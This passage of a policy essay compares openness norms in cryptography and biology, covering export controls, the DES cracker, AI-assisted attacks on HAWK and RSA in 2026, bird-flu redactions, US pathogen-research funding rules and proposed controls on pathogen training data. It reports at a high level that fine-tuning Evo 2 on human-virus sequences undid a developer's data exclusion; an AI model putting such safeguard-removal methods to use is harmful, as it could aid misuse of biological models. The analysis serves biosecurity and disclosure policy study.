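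In a speech in January 1982, Inman, who had moved to the Central Intelligence Agency, urged scientists in other fields to accept similar reviews and warned that Congress might otherwise impose something stricter. A National Academies panel disagreed, and its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), recommended no restrictions of any kind on university research outside a narrow set of technologies. A technology belonged to this set only if it was developing fast, had a direct military use, would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term benefit, and was unavailable from countries with weaker controls.

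Wallerstein doubted that voluntary review would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and the reviewing agency understood the subject. Even in cryptography, one person could defeat the system. In 1989, after the NSA objected, Xerox held back a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. John Gilmore, a computer programmer and activist, obtained a copy and posted it on the internet. This was a small instance of the unilateralist's curse, unless the paper was harmless, in which case it showed the benefit of one person being able to act alone.

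### Encryption as a munition

Export law gave the government a wider power than any of these arrangements. Until 1996 it applied to a researcher's work in three steps:

1. The State Department listed encryption as a munition, so anyone who wanted to send an encryption program abroad needed a licence.
2. The rules also covered technical data about listed items. National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that officials had applied this to open scientific meetings inside the United States, since a foreigner in the audience might carry the data home.
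3. The rules exempted technical data in the public domain, but the State Department treated encryption software as an article rather than as data. Publishing a program therefore did not free it from control.

In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the rules were unconstitutional where they required researchers to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas, but the State Department kept the rules.

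In 1994 the State Department decided that the engineer Philip Karn could freely export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several ciphers. But it then ruled that a floppy disk containing the same code was a munition.

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators opened a criminal case under the same rule in 1993 to find out whether he had exported a munition without a licence. MIT's university press published the program's source code as a book in 1995. Prosecutors closed the case without charges in January 1996, by which time people around the world had been using PGP for years.

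Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court in 1995. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and in 1992 the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and then that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 by two votes to one. The full appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The case put pressure on the government but left no binding appeals ruling.

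In November 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department, which controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The department did not normally control published software, but it made an exception for encryption, so a program on a website was still controlled even though a printed copy was not. In January 2000 it lifted most of these controls. Companies could sell most mass-market encryption products to most countries after a single technical review, and anyone could put public source code online after notifying the government of its address. China's draft export controls on AI, from October 2026, likewise exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

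### Why cryptographers publish attacks

Most of these disputes concerned new ciphers, which help people keep secrets. Cryptographers also publish attacks, which seems harder to justify because attacks help people steal secrets. Their reasons for doing so go back to the nineteenth century.

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the modern preference for openness in computer security to this principle. The paper accepts that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, but it argues against relying on secrecy, which gives designers a false sense of safety and keeps out people who would have found their mistakes.

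Kerckhoffs's principle covers designs, but it can be extended to attacks. Nobody can prove that a practical cipher such as DES is secure, so people trust it because capable researchers have tried to break it and failed. If researchers hid their successes, a cipher's survival through years of study would be little evidence of its security. Engineers can also replace a broken algorithm with different mathematics while keeping the same message, network and user.

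The DES-cracking machine of 1998 put this reasoning into practice. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys, and an attacker with enough hardware can try them all. Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1993 Michael Wiener published a design for a machine that would cost $1 million and take three and a half hours on average. American officials still described such attacks as out of reach for most people.

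The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, and in July 1998 it found the key to a public challenge message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. The group published the complete design in a book, *Cracking DES*, and laid out the source code so that readers abroad could scan it, because export law still exempted printed material.

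The machine was only partly responsible for the replacement of DES. The government had begun looking for a successor in 1997, adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001 and withdrew DES only in 2005. But in 1999 it restricted DES to older systems and told everyone else to use Triple DES, which encrypts three times. The machine gave attackers little they could not have worked out from Wiener's design, and its main effect was to convince people who had refused to believe the estimates.

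### What opened the field

Four explanations compete for the period from 1976 to 2000, and they account for different parts of it.

Exploitation risk explains little of the changes in cryptographers' openness. Breaking DES became about eighty times cheaper, and cryptographers pointed this out and then published more. The claim that rising risk reduces openness fails at the third step of the four-step chain. Researchers concluded that a cheap attack was a reason to warn people, because a defence existed and its users could adopt it.

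The state's own interests explain the restrictions much better. According to Wallerstein, the NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt encryption it could not break, that they would learn their own ciphers were weak, and that publication would endanger American codes. Only the last is a fear that someone would exploit a finding against the people it was supposed to protect. The first two are about the agency losing access to other people's messages. A government mainly afraid of criminals breaking American ciphers would also have wanted longer keys, but in the 1990s exporters could most easily get approval for encryption with 40-bit keys, which was weak enough to break.

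The availability of encryption abroad made the export controls less useful but does not explain when they ended. The programme in IACR's *Crypto 81 proceedings*, from an early open conference on cryptography, lists speakers from Britain, West Germany, Sweden and Israel, alongside an NSA official on a panel about national and commercial security. Fifteen years later, Clinton still asserted in his order that exporting encryption could do harm even where comparable products were available abroad. Officials had long known about foreign competition and had judged slowing the spread of strong encryption worthwhile.

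Commercial demand fits the timing best. Banks and computer companies wanted encryption in the 1970s, as Hellman argued to Stanford's lawyer, and Wallerstein conceded that too much secrecy might damage national security by leaving businesses exposed. Online trade greatly increased this demand in the late 1990s, and American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. Bernstein's court victories added legal pressure in the same years, so commerce was not the only cause. Most likely, academics opened the field because they wanted to publish and broke no law by doing so, and business and the courts later made the government stop resisting.

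### The attacks of 2026

AI changed the cost of finding attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way of proving who sent a message). HAWK was a candidate for the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to survive attack by a future quantum computer, and had withstood two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

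HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in the grid that shortens the search for the key. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long for the same security, which removes much of its appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the method with working code in July. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

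The September records that gave PostQuantum.com its title were also public. RSA challenge numbers are large numbers used to test how long an RSA key must be. The factoring record, 829 bits since 2020, rose to 862 bits when Eric Lu used the coding agent Devin and to 896 bits when Stephen Weis used Claude, both with adapted open-source software. Weis said many organisations with large collections of graphics processors could now break 1024-bit keys. In November, Digg reported in *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) that one weakness bypassed older signature protections and the other made it easier to factor many keys together.

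On 30 November Anthropic published results about lattices, including a quantum attack on the type of lattice used in the new post-quantum standards. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

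| 2026 case | Is the target in use? | What can replace it? | What did the finders release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | No, only a candidate | Other candidates | Method and working code |
| RSA records, September | Rarely at these lengths | Longer keys or new standards | The factored numbers |
| 1024-bit RSA, November | In old systems | Longer keys or new standards | An announcement of two weaknesses |
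| Lattice results, 30 November | Yes, and spreading | Less efficient lattice systems | The mathematics |
| Undisclosed weaknesses, 5 December | Yes, widely | Post-quantum standards, after a long migration | Their existence |

The lattice results concern standards that organisations are already adopting, so deployment alone does not distinguish the withheld findings from the published ones. The lattice results were safe to publish because nobody can use them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the attack would need a large quantum computer and far more than 2^1000 operations against the weakest versions of the standards. Anthropic had shown the work to several members of the group two weeks before publication. Similarly, the July results included an attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES that was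 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessors but still far from practical.

How easily an algorithm can be replaced explains more. HAWK's designers lost years of work when it was withdrawn, but the public was not harmed. Replacing an algorithm that billions of devices use takes years, even when the replacement is ready. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to move their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Replacing an encryption algorithm also protects only future messages, not those an eavesdropper has already recorded. The NSA warns in an advisory, quoted at length in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

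The DES machine, however, does not fit this explanation well. In 1998 DES was in wide use and its permanent successor did not yet exist, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation published everything about the machine. This may be because DES's weakness was already well known, and the machine only showed how much it would cost to exploit. The attack also required custom hardware, whereas a mathematical shortcut can spread as a file.

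Later cases are closer to those of 2026. In 2008 a team used a flaw in MD5, an algorithm that computes short fingerprints of files, to forge a certificate that web browsers would trust. The team announced the result but held back details of its improved method for some months while the companies that issue certificates switched algorithms. In 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI broke SHA-1, another fingerprint algorithm, and waited 90 days before releasing their code. Cryptographers were already willing to delay publishing the most usable part of an attack on a deployed algorithm. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further by withholding the name of the target and giving no date for publication.

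### What the secrecy bought

Clues to the target emerged within about a day. The NSA's guidance treated some algorithms as more urgent than others, and from this Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred that the weakness probably affected 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of algorithms common on the web. Schneier then reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve was broken, in the broad sense in which cryptographers use the word. If they are right, attackers now know where to look, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom described, but they still have to find the method, which may take skill and a great deal of computing.

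Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the silence harmed defenders. The government standards body, NIST, named no affected algorithms, briefed experts could not speak, and everyone else had to plan from rumours. Soghoian fears a rushed migration that breaks important systems. The public also can't check the December findings, though British officials confirmed that the discovery exists. A complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, as the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), which discusses the July results, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys.

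How long the method stays secret depends on how soon others rediscover it. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, although they did not make clear in their statement whether they found the same ones. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that lag holds for cryptography, a foreign laboratory could have the method before the two companies, let alone hospitals and small businesses, have finished protecting their systems. The secrecy would then last a few months, compared with four years for Cocks's method. That would still be useful if organisations spent the time replacing algorithms, which is a reason for the public warning that accompanied the secrecy.

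### The NSA returns

The researchers did not make this decision alone, which weakens it as evidence of their norms. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. According to Geo News' sources, at the NSA's request, Anthropic paused its AI cryptography research in October, Google largely stopped in November, and OpenAI also paused. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

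The NSA's aims have partly changed since the 1970s. It once tried to slow the spread of strong encryption, and it now urges its adoption. But the pause it is asking for would give it more control over research than the 1981 study group offered. Under voluntary review, researchers finished their work, sent the NSA a copy and could ignore its advice. A pause stops the work before there is anything to review. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that one reason for seeking a pause was intelligence officials' fear that China could steal the research from the laboratories. Withholding publication would not prevent such theft, but a pause would keep the discoveries from being made in the first place.

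Commercial motives explain this episode poorly, because Anthropic had advertised its models' skill at cryptography in July and lost nearly two months of research to the pause. Fear of exploitation and the state's interest both fit, but they are hard to separate because both are reasons for secrecy here. The best evidence that the companies had reasons of their own comes from July, when Anthropic published the HAWK attack and asked what researchers should do if a model broke cryptography that was in use. It had therefore distinguished such attacks from others before the reported pause began, although it was already consulting the government.

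Cryptographers outside the companies have so far accepted delays in disclosure but resisted other restrictions. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports caution in disclosing attacks on deployed systems but opposes slowing research, because mathematical discoveries do not stay inside national borders. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The outside group that reviewed the lattice results asked AI laboratories to share even their failures, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into attacking each one. Green had argued in July that there could be no better time for powerful public attacks, because the world was choosing its new algorithms anyway (quoted in Willison, 2026).

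None of them blames Anthropic for publishing the HAWK attack, and Soghoian complains of too much silence. By the test that Merton's treatment of Cavendish suggests, cryptography's openness norm had survived into December 2026. The norm allows researchers to delay the details of a usable attack, and most of the pressure to withhold more than that came from the government.

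## Biology from the mousepox paper to controls on pathogen data

Some diseases have no vaccine or treatment, so by Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria biologists have better reasons than cryptographers to withhold a dangerous finding. But biologists have published nearly everything. The US government has restricted biology mainly by choosing which experiments to pay for. The newest proposals apply to the data used to train AI models, not to papers.

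### From mousepox to horsepox

In early 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for mice published a paper on a genetically modified mousepox virus that killed many of the mice, including vaccinated and naturally resistant ones. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, describes the worry that someone could use the same technique to make smallpox deadlier. After the anthrax letters later that year, George Poste, who chaired a Defense Department task force on bioterrorism, called on biology to "lose its innocence" and accept some vetting of research.

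Officials had mostly tried to control samples of dangerous microbes by regulating which laboratories held them and who could handle them. In 2002, virologists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. This showed that someone with the sequence and enough skill didn't need a sample, which gave officials a reason to control information too.

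Scientists reacted quickly. In early 2003, 32 journal editors, most of them American, agreed to change or reject papers if "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits". Some of the same editors also worried that security reviews would damage science. Late that year, the National Academies report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern" and recommended that existing safety committees review them before the work began. These were experiments that would:

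- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs
- make a microbe more harmful
- make a microbe spread more easily
- change which species a microbe infects
- help a microbe escape detection
- turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon

In 2005 scientists published the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, and then a reconstruction of the virus. The journals decided that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel created in 2004 to advise the US government, quickly agreed, and there was little public debate, according to *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014).

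The horsepox paper of 2018 followed the same pattern. A team at the University of Alberta built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA it bought from a company for about $100,000. The horsepox genome is nearly thirty times as long as polio's. The team wanted a safer smallpox vaccine, but critics feared the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. A committee at the journal *PLOS ONE* judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the journal published the paper. American funding rules did not apply because a drug company had paid for the work and the laboratory was in Canada.

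Part of the cost of exploitation fell between polio and horsepox, and scientists and editors discussed the danger openly throughout. These are the first two steps of the claim that cheaper exploitation makes research communities less open. Evidence of the third step, a change in what researchers share, is much harder to find.

### The bird flu papers

The one serious attempt to redact papers concerned H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had made a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison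 had reached a similar result. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

US officials asked the advisory board to review both papers. The board had no power to stop publication, but late in 2011 it recommended that the journals leave out details that could help someone misuse the research. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (Murdock and Koepsell, 2014) recounts that the scientists and editors accepted this with conditions. The journals' next steps would depend on whether the government could get the missing details to those with a legitimate need, such as public health laboratories tracking the virus.

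In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible among mammals. The pause applied to new experiments rather than publication, and after an extension it lasted a year. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that they defended the safety and importance of their work even as they paused it.

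In February a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva concluded that the journals should publish both papers in full rather than redact them, partly because nobody had a practical way to limit access to the details. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence for his manuscript, under a European regulation meant to stop the spread of weapons. This delayed publication and made it harder to share the redacted details abroad.

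The advisory board met again at the end of March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12–6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's. The board cited new information, some of it not public, which suggested that the research was less immediately useful to an attacker and more useful to public health than the board had thought. One member disputed this account in a letter leaked to the press, complaining of "a bias toward finding a solution" that would get everyone out of a difficult situation.

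Both accounts may be partly right. The researchers had clarified their results, which gave the board a reason to change its mind. But the board also had to choose between publishing everything and withholding the details from everyone, because the government had not built the system for sharing them with vetted users.

The dispute did not make redaction an accepted practice. Blame fell on both sides, because some scientists had supported the board's original recommendation. But Fouchier declared that he "would not be silenced by the Americans anymore" and continued with European funding. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye note that in a later paper in *Cell* he stated that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had not funded the work. They take this as a warning that scientists may avoid American money if it can lead to censorship.

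### From reviewing experiments to refusing to fund them

The H5N1 dispute also showed that the United States had no general policy on research that could create a pandemic virus. Over the next fourteen years, the government wrote a series of such policies. Almost all dealt with funding, since the government can attach conditions to its own grants but needs a law to regulate private research.

| Date | Measure | Research covered | Effect |
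|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on dual-use research of concern | Work with 15 listed agents that could have any of seven effects | Funding agencies review risks and benefits |
| February 2013 | Health department framework for H5N1 | Work that could make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals | The department must approve funding |
| September 2014 | Policy for institutions | Same as in 2012 | Universities must review the work too |
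| October 2014 | Funding pause | Work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Funding stops until a new policy is ready |
| 2017 | Rules on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Work that could turn any pathogen into one likely to cause a pandemic | Department-level review; the health department ends its pause |
| May 2024 | Combined policy, due to start in May 2025 | Both earlier categories, with broader definitions | One set of rules for all agencies |
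| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more harmful | Funding stops until a new policy is ready |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Seven outcomes, in any biological agent | Permanent ban on federal funding |

Much of this tightening had little to do with published papers. The government announced the 2014 pause after federal laboratories had mistakenly shipped live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. The 2025 order followed years of argument over whether the COVID-19 virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Epstein finds no definitive evidence either way. Laboratory accidents can happen without anyone exploiting published research, so the later rules are weak evidence that fear of misuse closes a field.

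Between 2013 and 2017, officials moved from requiring openness to allowing exceptions. Under the 2013 framework, they could fund H5N1 research of this kind only if they expected the results to be "broadly shared", which excluded work too sensitive to publish. The 2017 guidance replaced this with "responsibly communicated" because, in Epstein's account, sharing some results broadly might make misuse more likely.

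The 2017 rules also contained what Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. Researchers could create an enhanced pathogen only if it was a credible source of a future pandemic, since otherwise the experiment would create a danger that might never have arisen. The 2024 policy dropped this requirement, and Epstein finds the omission hard to explain.

### What is in force in December 2026

The United States Government (2026) approved the present policy on 20 July and released it on 28 July, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Its list of outcomes includes six of the seven experiments of concern from 2003. The 2003 list was a reason for extra review, but the outcomes now help define the work that the government will not fund. The policy also bans funding for recreating extinct pathogens,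 such as the 1918 virus, whose reconstruction the advisory board had supported in 2005.

The ban covers an experiment if it has a substantial risk of one of these outcomes and could cause serious harm to society. Researchers must state in writing whether the ban covers their work. If it might, an independent body reviews the work, normally within 90 days. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

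The new system is only partly running. The government set deadlines of mid-October for creating the review body, mid-November for agencies' guidance to universities, and mid-January 2027 for universities to form their own review committees. The suspension ordered in May 2025 continues. According to an NIH notice quoted on the University of Maine's *research compliance* page, the agency ended support for such work in foreign countries that are of concern or have inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* states that the flagged projects stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements.

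*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In the same report, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, worries that officials could apply the policy's vague wording too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is intended to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

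The policy restricts publication much less than it restricts publicly funded research. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter review for risky manuscripts. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, adds that the government does not intend to impede publication. A researcher who finishes a permitted experiment can therefore publish the results much as before, unless the grant came with conditions.

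### Why journals flagged so few papers

Rappert collected the available figures on how often journals and funders had found research worrying. The American Society for Microbiology sent 3 of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review after adopting the editors' guidance of 2003. The Nature Publishing Group flagged 28 of about 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, flagged two applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned both down on scientific grounds. As far as Rappert could tell, no formal civilian review since 2003 had ultimately concluded that the risks of a piece of research outweighed its benefits.

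The simplest explanation is that few papers are dangerous. Most biology has nothing to do with making pathogens more dangerous, so one would expect a tiny share in Nature's figures. This explanation is less convincing for a microbiology society, especially since American spending on biodefence research grew by billions of dollars after 2001 and much of it went to work that might raise concern.

A journal with weak review will reject almost nothing even if its submissions are dangerous, so low rejection numbers don't show that the papers were safe. Reviewers had no agreed method for estimating how likely misuse was or how bad it would be, and scientists usually know little about what attackers can do or want. Rappert adds that reviewers generally took the benefits of research for granted but wanted proof of harm.

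Reviewers also look at one paper at a time, usually after the research is done. By 2005 scientists had been publishing research on the 1918 virus for years, and each new paper added only a little to what was already public. The mousepox team later said that earlier work by other scientists, and later work of its own, had also pointed to ways of making viruses deadlier, but these papers drew little attention.

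The record of the 2017 rules supports this explanation. In seven years the health department reviewed only four projects under them. It approved two with changes, paid for only the less risky part of a third, and refused the fourth. Yet in a survey by other researchers, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Epstein concludes that either the respondents had misunderstood the definition or most of this research was escaping review.

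Scientists may also hold things back before a reviewer sees them. In 2013 a team that had found a new type of botulinum toxin, which had no effective treatment, consulted several federal agencies and then published without the toxin's genetic sequence. The journal agreed that the team could withhold it until an antitoxin was ready. In a 2007 survey of American life scientists, nearly one in six respondents had changed their work because of worries about bioterrorism, though few of those invited had replied.

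The botulinum researchers withheld the sequence only while there was no defence, as the models of disclosure recommend. But few such cases are on record, and journals' counts leave out papers that nobody wrote. Weak review is the best-supported explanation of the counts, but that doesn't mean many dangerous papers passed review, because the danger also depends on how much a reader can do with a paper.

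### What written methods leave out

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye argue that reviewers overestimated the danger of the H5N1 papers by assuming a skilled reader could repeat the experiments from the text. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words. Methods sections are usually short summaries that omit most of the failures.

Their main example comes from the J. Craig Venter Institute, where scientists spent years learning to move a whole bacterial genome into another cell. The published paper covers the difficulties in two sentences, although the attempts had failed for two years and the scientist in charge had asked to work on something else. Later a colleague worked beside her, using the same chemicals and copying what she did, but got only 20 successful transplants while she got about 2,000.

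The poliovirus work was also hard to transfer. A researcher who had spent six years in the Stony Brook laboratory could not repeat his own work after returning to Belgium. Making a weapon takes further skills, such as producing a microbe in large quantities and keeping it alive after release. Even with state support, Soviet scientists at three institutes took 20 years to develop an antibiotic-resistant strain of plague.

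Some of the evidence is weaker. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye also cite the drug company Amgen, which failed to reproduce 89% of the findings in 53 major cancer papers. The failures may reflect how much skill the experiments required, but many of the findings may also have been wrong. The examples also concern whether an outsider can follow a paper, so they are less relevant to trained virologists. Fouchier and Kawaoka reached related results in separate laboratories, so in 2011 at least two expert teams could do this kind of work without a published paper to copy.

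If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, redacting a paper achieves little, because the text alone is not enough to reproduce the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye propose that reviewers visit the laboratory and interview the people who handled the samples to find out how hard the work was. They note that the advisory board did not interview these people before it recommended redaction in 2011.

### Whether AI lowers the barrier

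AI assistants may weaken this argument because, unlike a methods section, they can suggest why an experiment failed and what to try next. In 2025 researchers led by the non-profit SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's model o3 scored about 44% on the test. The model had evidently learned at least some of the knowledge that people had thought of as tacit.

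In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial that tested practical laboratory work rather than the ability to answer questions. The 153 participants, all novices, spent up to eight weeks on tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the trial was too small to show whether the models had helped.

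The colleague at the Venter Institute had an expert at the next bench and still got a hundredth of the results, which suggests that even good advice is not enough to teach some skills. But both the test and the trial used models from 2025, and models have improved greatly since. The trial also recruited beginners, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe expect help to matter most to people who already have some skill. A partly trained biologist who can handle samples but keeps making the same mistake might gain more from an AI model than a beginner would. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. These safeguards were a precaution and do not show that such help works.

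Together, these results suggest that AI has made it easier to acquire the knowledge needed for exploitation, but they do not show how much easier it has made the work that requires hands-on skill.

### From papers to data and models

General-purpose chatbots are trained mostly on text, but some AI models are trained on biological data, such as the genetic sequences of viruses, and can predict or design new sequences. Such a model may learn how a pathogen works from a dataset that no human would read as instructions. For this reason, some biologists have shifted their attention from papers to training data.

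Two leading models were trained without some of this data. The developers of ESM3, a model of proteins, removed viral proteins from its training data, and the developers of Evo 2, a model of whole genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models therefore performed worse on tasks involving these viruses.

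Some of the same researchers easily weakened this protection by fine-tuning Evo 2, or training it further, on the sequences of viruses that infect humans. The new version was better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The experiment restored only some ability, since predicting a sequence is well short of designing a working virus. But it showed that others can undo a developer's decision to leave out data if the model and the missing data are both available to download.

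Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose controlling the data itself, through five Biosecurity Data Levels.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | How viruses with the potential to cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection |
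| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment |
| BDL-4 | Which changes would make potential pandemic viruses worse than their known natural forms |

Anyone could use BDL-0 data, and controls would become stricter at each level. For the most sensitive data, researchers would send their programs to a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that keeps the data inside and releases only checked results. The proposal concerns newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already on the internet.

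The levels rest on Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption that a model needs data from experiments on what viruses do, such as how well they spread, to learn which changes are dangerous. That assumption may turn out to be wrong. They acknowledge that some models can already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will survive and multiply. If ordinary sequences are enough for future models to learn which changes are dangerous, controlling BDL-3 and BDL-4 data will achieve much less.

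The idea of controlling pathogen data has support, though less than some reports suggest. After a 2025 conference on the risks of biotechnology, more than 100 researchers endorsed a general appeal to prevent the use of AI for bioweapons. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposed a framework that built on the appeal's call for data controls. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* describes the 100 researchers as endorsing the framework itself, which goes further than the proposal's own account. In the same article, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the proposal, argues that legitimate researchers should have access to the data but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

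Access to the models themselves can have tiers too. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four levels of risk and recommends fully open release only for the lowest. For riskier tools, a developer can keep the model on its own computers and let users send it questions, which allows the developer to monitor use and keep safeguards in place. A user who downloads the model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot get it back.

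Companies already restrict access to some biological tools. Google DeepMind lets anyone query AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, but gives the full model only to academic and other non-commercial users. Carter and Butchello note that companies also guard tools and data for commercial reasons, so such restrictions are poor evidence that companies fear misuse, even when they resemble biosecurity measures.

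In a study published in *Science*, Microsoft researchers and colleagues tested whether AI tools could disguise dangerous genetic sequences from companies that sell DNA. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, now controls access to the study's riskier data and tools. The advisory board wanted a similar arrangement for H5N1 in 2011, but nobody had then built a system for sharing the withheld details.

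Federal rules do not require any of this. Unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, the July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a government group will monitor the field instead. A laboratory must still follow the policy to build a design in a federally funded experiment. The limits on American researchers' design work itself are mostly voluntary.

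### The COVID-19 objection

Critics worry that controls of this kind would slow the response to the next pandemic. COVID-19 is the obvious test case. Scientists posted the virus's genome publicly in January 2020, and Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer about nine weeks later. Similarly, the American Society for Microbiology expects the July 2026 funding ban to impede the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

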